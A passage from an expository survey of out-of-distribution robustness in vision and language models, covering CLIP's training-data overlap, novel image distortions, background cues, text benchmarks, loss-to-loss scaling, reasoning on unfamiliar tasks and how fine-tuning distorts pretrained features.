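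Counting how often dogs appear in the training data does not distinguish photographs of dogs from drawings, and CLIP's most striking gains were on sketches and other renditions. One possible reason was that CLIP had already seen the test images during training. LAION-400M, an open dataset about the same size as OpenAI's, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized 69% of the sketches with almost exact copies in its training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

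In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed this advantage and retrained the model. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training photos. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training photo by comparing the two images' embeddings from an existing CLIP model. They then deleted every LAION image more similar to the test image than that photo was, so that the remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet's own training set.

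For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, at 68.3%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The retrained model therefore still had about 31 points of effective robustness, so close matches could explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

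The procedure left many other drawings in the data. For example, it might remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image but keep sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP might have learned from the remaining drawings how drawings differ from photographs, and combined that with what it had learned about dogs from photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether they kept fine textures such as fur. They used 13,000 of these to train classifiers, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural or as renditions were labeled correctly. The classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, since several contained images of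 the wrong kind.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size. Figures are average accuracies on the cleaned tests, in percent.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Putting them back restored the accuracy (second row), so the missing renditions caused the fall, not some other side effect of the filtering. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample, and this ratio was nearly the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images.

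The two experiments are compatible because they removed different things. The first experiment deleted the close matches to all six test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before. CLIP can recognize a sketch without having seen a near copy of it, but its high accuracy on sketches depends on having seen many images in that general style.

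The model still learned something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that training only on natural images didn't reduce effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of photographs. Renditions in the training data therefore can't explain CLIP's gains on those tests, although the greater variety of its photographs might.

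### Distortions designed to be new

These results suggest that models might do well on unusual images only because their training data contain similar ones. Testing this requires images unlike anything on the web. ImageNet-C, a standard test from 2019 that adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artifacts to photos, no longer works for this because web pages contain many noisy, blurred and badly compressed images.

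Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions for this purpose, each with five levels of intensity:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photo with a small picture of similar average color.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photo sideways and separates its color channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the photo as short, bent strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
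- Geometric shapes covers the photo with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photos.

They applied these to ImageNet photos from 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, which gave more than 130,000 test images.

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models. A search of LAION easily turned up images resembling those in ImageNet-C. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, where their scores had levelled off. Finally, they measured how far each dataset is from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network, here a CLIP model, computes from them. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

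Together, the evidence makes it likely that the strongest distortions are at least very rare in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the new distortions are absent from the web. Glitch effects, for example, are an established style in digital art. The search shows only that the old distortions are common, and a test can be hard for reasons other than novelty.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and, in a laboratory experiment, had 19 people classify 600 images each. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large models trained on web data, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

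| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
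| Average | 67.5 | 66.8 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and beat them easily on the other three. GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024 that can read images, averaged 54.1%. People had been far ahead in similar comparisons a few years earlier.

Large web-trained models succeeded on distortions absent from their training data, while the ResNet-50 mostly failed. This suggests that their robustness did not come only from coverage, and that they had learned ways of recognizing objects that still work when the usual textures or outlines are missing. Coverage still had a large effect. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP-based model on 336,000 images with these distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

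Other features of the test may also have favored the models. Most of them had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the categories and type of photo matched their training data and only the distortion was new. EVA models are also pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help when shapes or stickers cover an object, in which case those distortions would be closer to the models' training than they appear.

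The models did not see as people do. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person got the same images right or wrong:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two agreed in this sense, and p_e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A κ of 1 means they failed on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance. The values reached only about 0.4. At the highest intensity, stickers covered about 92% of the object on average, and some models still named it correctly, probably from the background still visible.

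### Misleading backgrounds

Using the background to recognize an object helps only while backgrounds remain typical. As the 2021 Stanford report predicted, a model is likely to learn a misleading cue that holds throughout its training data. The background can be such a cue, since web photos usually show polar bears on snow.

One early check used Waterbirds, a test with the same birds pasted onto different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds over water but 70.1% over land. CLIP recognized 99.1% of landbirds over land and 90.5% over water.

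Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same effect in real photographs. Their test, CounterAnimal, contains 13,100 photos of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They labeled the backgrounds by hand and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They kept the animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photos with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

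Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photos. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on ImageNet were more robust, the reverse of the results on sketches and renditions. Part of that difference reflects overall accuracy, though, because ImageNet models tend to do better on the easy photos too. Pairing models from their results with similar accuracy on the easy photos gives a closer comparison (in percent):

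| Model and training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 81.8 | 68.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 |

In these pairs, CLIP ranges from half a point better to about 5 points worse on the hard photos. It loses the large advantage it had on the ImageNet variants, but it is not drastically less robust. The selection of photos also puts CLIP at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, much as the selection for ImageNet-A disadvantaged the ResNet.

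More data of the same kind hardly helped. For one size of CLIP model, the drop from easy to hard photos was 20.9 points after training on 400 million LAION pairs and 20.0 points after training on 2 billion (LAION-2B). Larger models trained on LAION-2B had smaller drops, down to 10.6 points for the largest. Stricter filtering also helped. A ViT-L/14 had a drop of 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B but 9.4 when trained on DataComp, a more strictly filtered set about half the size.

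Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect CLIP to learn such associations. Their simplified model resembles Zhao's toy example, with the object as the core feature and the background as the shortcut. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps match images with captions. If the background feature is strong and almost always matches the caption in training, the model relies on it and makes many errors when the background and caption disagree. They also fine-tuned CLIP models on images in which 80% of each class had a particular background color. Training with captions gave no more robustness to a change of color than training with class labels, even when the captions named the color. Fang and colleagues likewise found that neither language nor the contrastive loss makes a model robust by itself.

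Two later studies question how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from the backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that uses masks to separate an object from its surroundings before classifying it. For two strong models, the gaps between the groups stayed at around 10% and 6% either way, so reliance on the background could not fully explain the drop.

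*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined which part of each photo CLIP was using. Its method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time, and measures how much this weakens the match between the image and the predicted class name. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the proportion attributable to the background was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Differences in pose may also matter, since a flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, while one in water is usually standing.

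Backgrounds can still affect a model that relies mainly on the object. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, including beaches, railway tracks and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may come from flaws in the edited images. However, this experiment changes the setting deliberately, whereas photos sorted by background can also differ in pose, distance and lighting.

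Web data also contains misleading cues other than backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP resists spurious visual correlations better than linear classifiers, but is much worse at handling ambiguous class names and writing inside images. For example, the word "crane" can match a bird or a machine. Larger CLIP models made fewer of these mistakes, and more detailed prompts also helped, especially with writing in the image.

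## Larger language models on unfamiliar text

For image classifiers, more varied training data improved robustness more than changes to the network did. Text researchers had to ask again what improves robustness, because language models were growing quickly and most tests used examples from the same source as the training data.

### Pretrained Transformers and older text models

Until about 2018, a typical text classifier turned each word into a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and learned from labeled examples how to combine them. One common design, the LSTM, reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. BERT and its successors use the Transformer, a network design that can relate any word in the text directly to any other. The whole network is pretrained on large amounts of text before it is fine-tuned.

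In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared 13 old and new models on seven datasets. They created shifts by splitting a dataset or by pairing two similar ones. For example, a model might be trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Japanese ones, or trained on SST-2, which contains short comments by film critics, and tested on IMDb's long reviews by ordinary viewers.

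The Transformers' scores usually fell much less. When models judged how similar two sentences were in meaning, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% on text from a different source, while the score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, rose slightly. A BERT model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another by training on telephone transcripts. It scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

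Model size did not explain the difference, because the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar text was no smaller for larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related model, than for smaller ones. RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while the GloVe word embeddings in some of the weaker models were trained on about 840 billion.

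Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence drops on text unlike its training data, which would let a system set such text aside for a person. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts and counted how many familiar ones it flagged by mistake. When the unfamiliar texts were posts from internet newsgroups, the older film-review classifiers also flagged nearly all the familiar reviews. The pretrained Transformers always did better than chance, but they were far from separating familiar and unfamiliar text cleanly.

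The advantage did not extend to every kind of shift. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on datasets that contained noisy examples and found that the pretrained Transformers were less robust than the older models.

### Harder shifts and the BOSS benchmark

Some of the shifts in these early tests were mild. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, compared popular datasets by meaning and found that SST-2's parent dataset and IMDb were one of the most similar pairs. A model they fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb, so IMDb hardly tested its robustness.

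Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks with 20 datasets. For each task, models train on one large, varied dataset and are tested on three others from different sources. Yuan and colleagues preferred test datasets that differed in meaning from the training set and caused a sharp drop in a fine-tuned model's score. The model fine-tuned on the Amazon dataset, for instance, scored only 49.9% on tweets.

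They then varied the size of the models, the number of training steps and examples, and the share of parameters that training could change. For most pairs of datasets, the two scores lay near a straight line, as in *Accuracy on the Line*. Two tasks behaved differently:

- In question answering, scores on the shifted tests rose slowly at first and much faster once the score on the original test was high.
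- In judging whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), the shifted score first fell as the original score rose, and then recovered.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn spurious correlations before they learn the task. In natural language inference, two sentences that share many words often agree in meaning, so counting shared words works well until a test includes pairs chosen to defeat it. In one case, as models became better at recognizing toxic comments, they did steadily worse on comments that an automated attack had altered to fool such models.

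BOSS also compares fine-tuning a small language model on thousands of labeled examples with putting a few solved examples in the prompt of a large one, leaving its parameters unchanged. The large model in the table is text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, which received a few examples from the training dataset. Scores are accuracies or F1 scores (which balance missed answers against false ones), in percent, and the shifted scores are averages over three datasets.

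| Task | Small model, original test | Large model, original test | Small model, shifted tests | Large model, shifted tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The small models scored higher on every original test, but the large model scored higher on four of the five averages on shifted data. It was ahead on only 9 of the 15 individual datasets. The choice of datasets also favors the large model, because for four of the tasks Yuan and colleagues had picked tests on which a fine-tuned T5 model did badly, and the small models are T5 models too.

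Examples from the shifted dataset did not reliably help more than examples from the original one. On the tweets, text-davinci-003 scored 65.1% when the examples were tweets and 68.9% when they were Amazon reviews. Question answering was an exception, perhaps because the datasets differ in the length and style of their questions. Yuan and colleagues warn that the large models' pretraining data may have included some of the test material, in which case that material would be shifted only for the small models.

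Model size seems to matter more when a model learns from its prompt than it did in the fine-tuning experiments of 2020. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models with examples from one set of film reviews and questions from another, using labels that were words unrelated to what they stood for. In one direction of transfer, accuracy ranged from 44% to 92%. Changing the dataset lowered the small models' accuracy by up to 36%, while the large models stayed near or above 90%.

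### Predicting one loss from another

Accuracy can hide gradual progress. On a test with four options, a model's accuracy may stay near 25% for a long time while the model assigns steadily more probability to the right answers. Studies of scale therefore often measure the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss on its own kind of training data from its number of parameters and training tokens. To extend such predictions to other data, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, some entirely code and others with almost none. For a model f₀ trained on dataset 0, they found that the loss on dataset 1 approximately follows

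L₁(f₀) ≈ K · (L₀(f₀) − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

Here L₀(f₀) is the model's loss on dataset 0. E₀ is the loss that a model with unlimited parameters and data would still have on dataset 0, since text can't be predicted perfectly. E₁|₀ is that same model's loss on dataset 1. The researchers estimate E₀ and E₁|₀ from scaling laws and then fit K and κ to the results.

The exponent κ determines whether the effect of further reductions in training loss on the loss for other data grows or shrinks. Suppose that E₀ = 2, E₁|₀ = 3 and K = 1. If κ = 2, lowering the training loss from 3 to 2.5 lowers the other loss from 4 to 3.25, but going on to 2.1 lowers it only to 3.01. If κ = 0.5, the same steps lower the other loss from 4 to 3.71 and then to 3.32, so the later step has the larger effect. In the experiments, κ was above 1 when models trained on English text were tested on pure code. For multiple-choice questions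 it was usually below 1, possibly because such questions resemble rare parts of the training data that a model learns late.

In either case the loss can't fall below E₁|₀, however large the model becomes. For several pairs of datasets, this floor was well above the loss a model could reach by training on dataset 1 directly. Scaling up a model trained on one kind of text therefore improves its performance on another kind, but does not replace training on that second kind.

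A similar formula relates the losses of models of the same size trained on the same amount of data from different datasets, which can save a developer many experiments. With 88 models already trained on one dataset, 8 more on a new dataset were enough to predict losses there with an R² of about 0.99. A scaling law fitted to those 8 models alone had an R² between 0.45 and 0.98. The curves also remained accurate for models with 3.3 billion parameters and 20 times the computation of any model in the fit.

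Predictions for individual tests were less reliable. The best method's predictions of the loss were off by an average of 1.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, but by 10.2% on a set of school science questions. Errors in estimating the two floors also matter more as the predictions extend further.

### What moves the curve

The formula describes one training recipe at a time. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed parts of the recipe one by one to see whether the curve moved, much as earlier work had done for image classifiers. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

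Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, as did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different design that processes text through a running internal state. Model size, context length and training algorithm settings had almost no effect.

The losses below are for models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. A lower loss is better. Llama is a Transformer, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and the average covers five tests.

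| Pretraining data | Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

Switching between Mamba and Llama changes the average by at most 0.16, while switching datasets can change it by almost 0.9. No dataset is best for everything. Educational pages give by far the lowest loss on exam questions, but general web pages give a slightly lower loss on everyday scenes. Nguyen and colleagues earlier found similar specialization when they trained CLIP on different sources of images.

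A larger model can still do much better on unfamiliar text, because it usually reaches a lower training loss and moves further along the curve. But two models with the same training data and the same training loss should do about equally well on other text, whatever their sizes. In the terms of the image studies, scale raises accuracy under shift without adding effective robustness.

Most of these models were small, and all were trained conventionally. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think much larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but they could not test this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the main result. It finds that, with a fixed corpus, models with equal loss have similar abilities, even when researchers randomize the network's design. It also finds that the relation between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks, and that on some tasks ability doesn't improve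 steadily as loss falls.

### From one unfamiliar test to another

Developers can't test every possible shift, so it would help to know whether success on one unfamiliar dataset indicates general robustness. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this question for natural language inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models from the open OPT and OLMo 2 families, ranging from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others.

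The scores on any two tests tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this common cause, Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation. At each checkpoint t of a fine-tuning run, they recorded the in-domain score s_t, on the dataset used for fine-tuning, and the score s_t^d on each other dataset d. They fitted a curve f^d that predicts the second from the first, and took the difference:

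e_t^d = s_t^d − f^d(s_t)

The partial correlation of two datasets is the ordinary correlation of these differences across checkpoints:

ρ = corr(e^d₁, e^d₂)

For example, the in-domain score at one checkpoint may predict 70% on test A and 60% on test B. If the model scores 74% and 57%, the differences are +4 and −3 percentage points. When the two differences have the same sign at most checkpoints, ρ is positive, and a model that does better than predicted on A tends to do so on B as well. The calculation resembles effective robustness, except that the fitted curve comes from a single model's training runs instead of a large collection of ordinary models.

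Partial correlations between tests showed no consistent pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models showed no stronger agreement. Scores after fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset were also uneven. The largest OPT model scored 76.8% on science questions (SciTail) but 49.7%, about chance, on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words. The largest OLMo 2 model did worse on SciTail (60.7%) but better on PAWS (69.6%).

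This result is compatible with smooth loss-to-loss curves, because those curves cover large changes in overall ability, and Boglioni and colleagues remove the effect of overall ability. The remaining variation may be partly noise, since each model had only three runs and few training examples. They studied one task and couldn't determine whether the pretraining data included the test data. Even so, a high score on one shifted dataset is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

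### Reasoning away from the training data

The datasets discussed so far contain ordinary language. A stronger claim is that language models also fail at reasoning when a problem is unlike their training data, even if its rules are simple.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction from how the models learn. A system trained to predict the next word in internet text should do better when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common kinds of text. This should hold even when probability is irrelevant to the task, such as decoding a cipher that replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet.

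They tested GPT-4 on such tasks, with these accuracies in percent:

| Task | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decoding a cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing the order of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97 | 53 |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare version) | 42 | 23 |
| Encoding a cipher (likely or unlikely input) | 21 | 11 |

GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the calculation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. When given a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, which is over 100 times rarer online than a 13-place shift, it incorrectly decoded a remark about something unplanned as a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

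GPT-4 in 2023 did not reason at length before answering. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason. While o1 improved greatly on many of them, it still did better when the answer was likely or the task was common.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, depends on familiar patterns. To control exactly what the models had seen, they trained new ones on short strings of letters and two operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

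In one test, models had to apply two operations in a row and write down each step. On combinations from the training data, every full solution was correct. When models were trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, only 0.01% of full solutions were correct, although the models had seen both operations. In another test, models trained on the operations in one order were tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right but wrote the wrong steps. Copying the familiar procedure still gave the right answer because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result.

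Models failed similarly on strings of unfamiliar length. Those trained on four-letter strings could not handle three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. However, they quickly learned a new combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With n training examples and a loss between 0 and B, the expected test error satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

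R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where R̂_train is the error on the training examples and Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The theorem gives an upper limit on error, so it can't show that a model must fail. When Δ = 1 the limit exceeds 2B, more than the largest possible loss, and a model could still make no errors at all.

### How far the claim reaches

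The letter experiments have an obvious weakness as evidence about large models. Training on only two operations gives a network little reason to learn what an operation is, or that operations can be combined freely. In the most extreme test, the training data did not include the second operation in any form, so the models had no way to learn what it did, and a person would fail too. The failure on the fourth combination is stronger evidence, but a model pretrained on mathematics, code and instructions has been trained on combinations of steps in a great many settings.

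Zhao and colleagues tried to answer the objection about size by testing models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and by fine-tuning two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same letter puzzles. The results were similar for all of them. This shows that narrow fine-tuning can produce narrow skills in a broadly trained model. It is weaker evidence of how a large model behaves in normal use, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may miss the richness of natural language.

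The strong reading of their claim, that models can only recombine what they have seen, must also account for new mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, open since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to Aaronson, the proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. He also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

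The solution could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found one. The proof combines known definitions and rules of inference, but so does every human proof. If "recombination" includes this, it doesn't limit what a model can discover.

A weaker claim survives, which is that models are less reliable on unusual inputs. A single proof can't refute it, since a checker can discard any number of failed attempts, whereas someone who asks an everyday question usually sees one answer. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, examined this kind of reliability in eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 16 prompts from each of six datasets and changed the politeness, spacing, punctuation, length or sentence form without changing the request. For prompt i, they calculated

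s(i) = √( (1/|V|) Σ_v Δ(i, v)² )

where V is the set of variations and Δ(i, v) is the change that variation v causes in some property of the response, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is zero only if that property never changes.

No model was stable on every measure, and which of two models was steadier could depend on the dataset. The wording of the answers changed most, which is not always a fault, since a model can give the same correct answer in different words. Omar and colleagues measure change, not error. Stronger models than these were available by the time the results appeared in October 2026.

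## How fine-tuning can undo robustness

CLIP's best results under shift came from zero-shot use. But people who sort satellite images or identify wildlife usually have labeled examples, and fine-tuning on those examples makes a model more accurate. It can also make the model worse at the same task when the inputs change. This differs from losing other abilities, as when a model tuned to recognize birds gets worse at recognizing cars.

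### Higher accuracy on ImageNet, lower accuracy elsewhere

The first sign that fine-tuning can undo robustness came in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Fitting only a new output layer to ImageNet made CLIP more accurate on ImageNet but did not raise its average accuracy under distribution shift. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, a near copy of ImageNet, but fell on four other tests, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R), with ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch in between.

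*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compared this with training the whole image network. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column averages the five shifted tests named above.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Shifted average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Output layer tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
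| Whole network tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

Tuning the whole network gained one more point on ImageNet but lost four under distribution shift. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 improved, but only to about the level expected of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. On the rough line fitted earlier to AlexNet and PNASNet, a model with 86.2% on ImageNet should score about 76.6% on ImageNetV2, so the tuned model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is about 0.2 points, compared with about 6 for zero-shot CLIP.

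*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that models pretrained on larger datasets have effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but gradually lose all of it by the time training converges.

A developer who looks only at ImageNet accuracy may not notice that fine-tuning has made a model less robust. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model twice for the same number of passes through the data, with learning rates (the size of each training step) that differed by a factor of ten. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

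### Feature distortion in a two-layer model

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this loss of robustness with a model simple enough to analyze exactly. A pretrained network turns an input into features, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. A new task usually needs a new head, which starts with random weights. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains the head and the features together.

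In the simplified model both parts are linear, so the prediction for an input x is

f(x) = vᵀBx

where the matrix B computes k features and v holds the head's weights. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y their correct answers. The loss is the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to the features is

∇_B L = 2v (XBᵀv − Y)ᵀ X

The middle factor is the current error, which is large while the head is still random. The last factor is the training data. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, and training never changes the features Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It causes errors because the same head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features.

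For example, suppose the input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is always 3.5x₁ + 3.5x₂. There is one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to their ideal value of 1. Only the head v is wrong, since it starts at 0.25 and should be 3.5. Every training example has the input (1, 0) and the answer 3.5.

Linear probing raises v to 3.5. The model is then right on (1, 0) and also on (0, 1), which it never saw.

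Full fine-tuning starts from a prediction of 0.25, an error of −3.25. The gradient is 2 × (−3.25) × 1 = −6.5 for v, 2 × (−3.25) × 0.25 ≈ −1.6 for b₁, and zero for b₂. Training therefore raises v and b₁ but leaves b₂ unchanged. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.9375. Training ends when v·b₁ reaches 3.5, at v = 1.75 and b₁ = 2. The model now fits its training data exactly, but on (0, 1) it predicts 1.75 × 1 = 1.75, half the right answer. Because b₁ also grew, the head v stopped at 1.75, short of the 3.5 needed for the unchanged feature b₂.

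Stopping earlier would not have helped, because v was even smaller then. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

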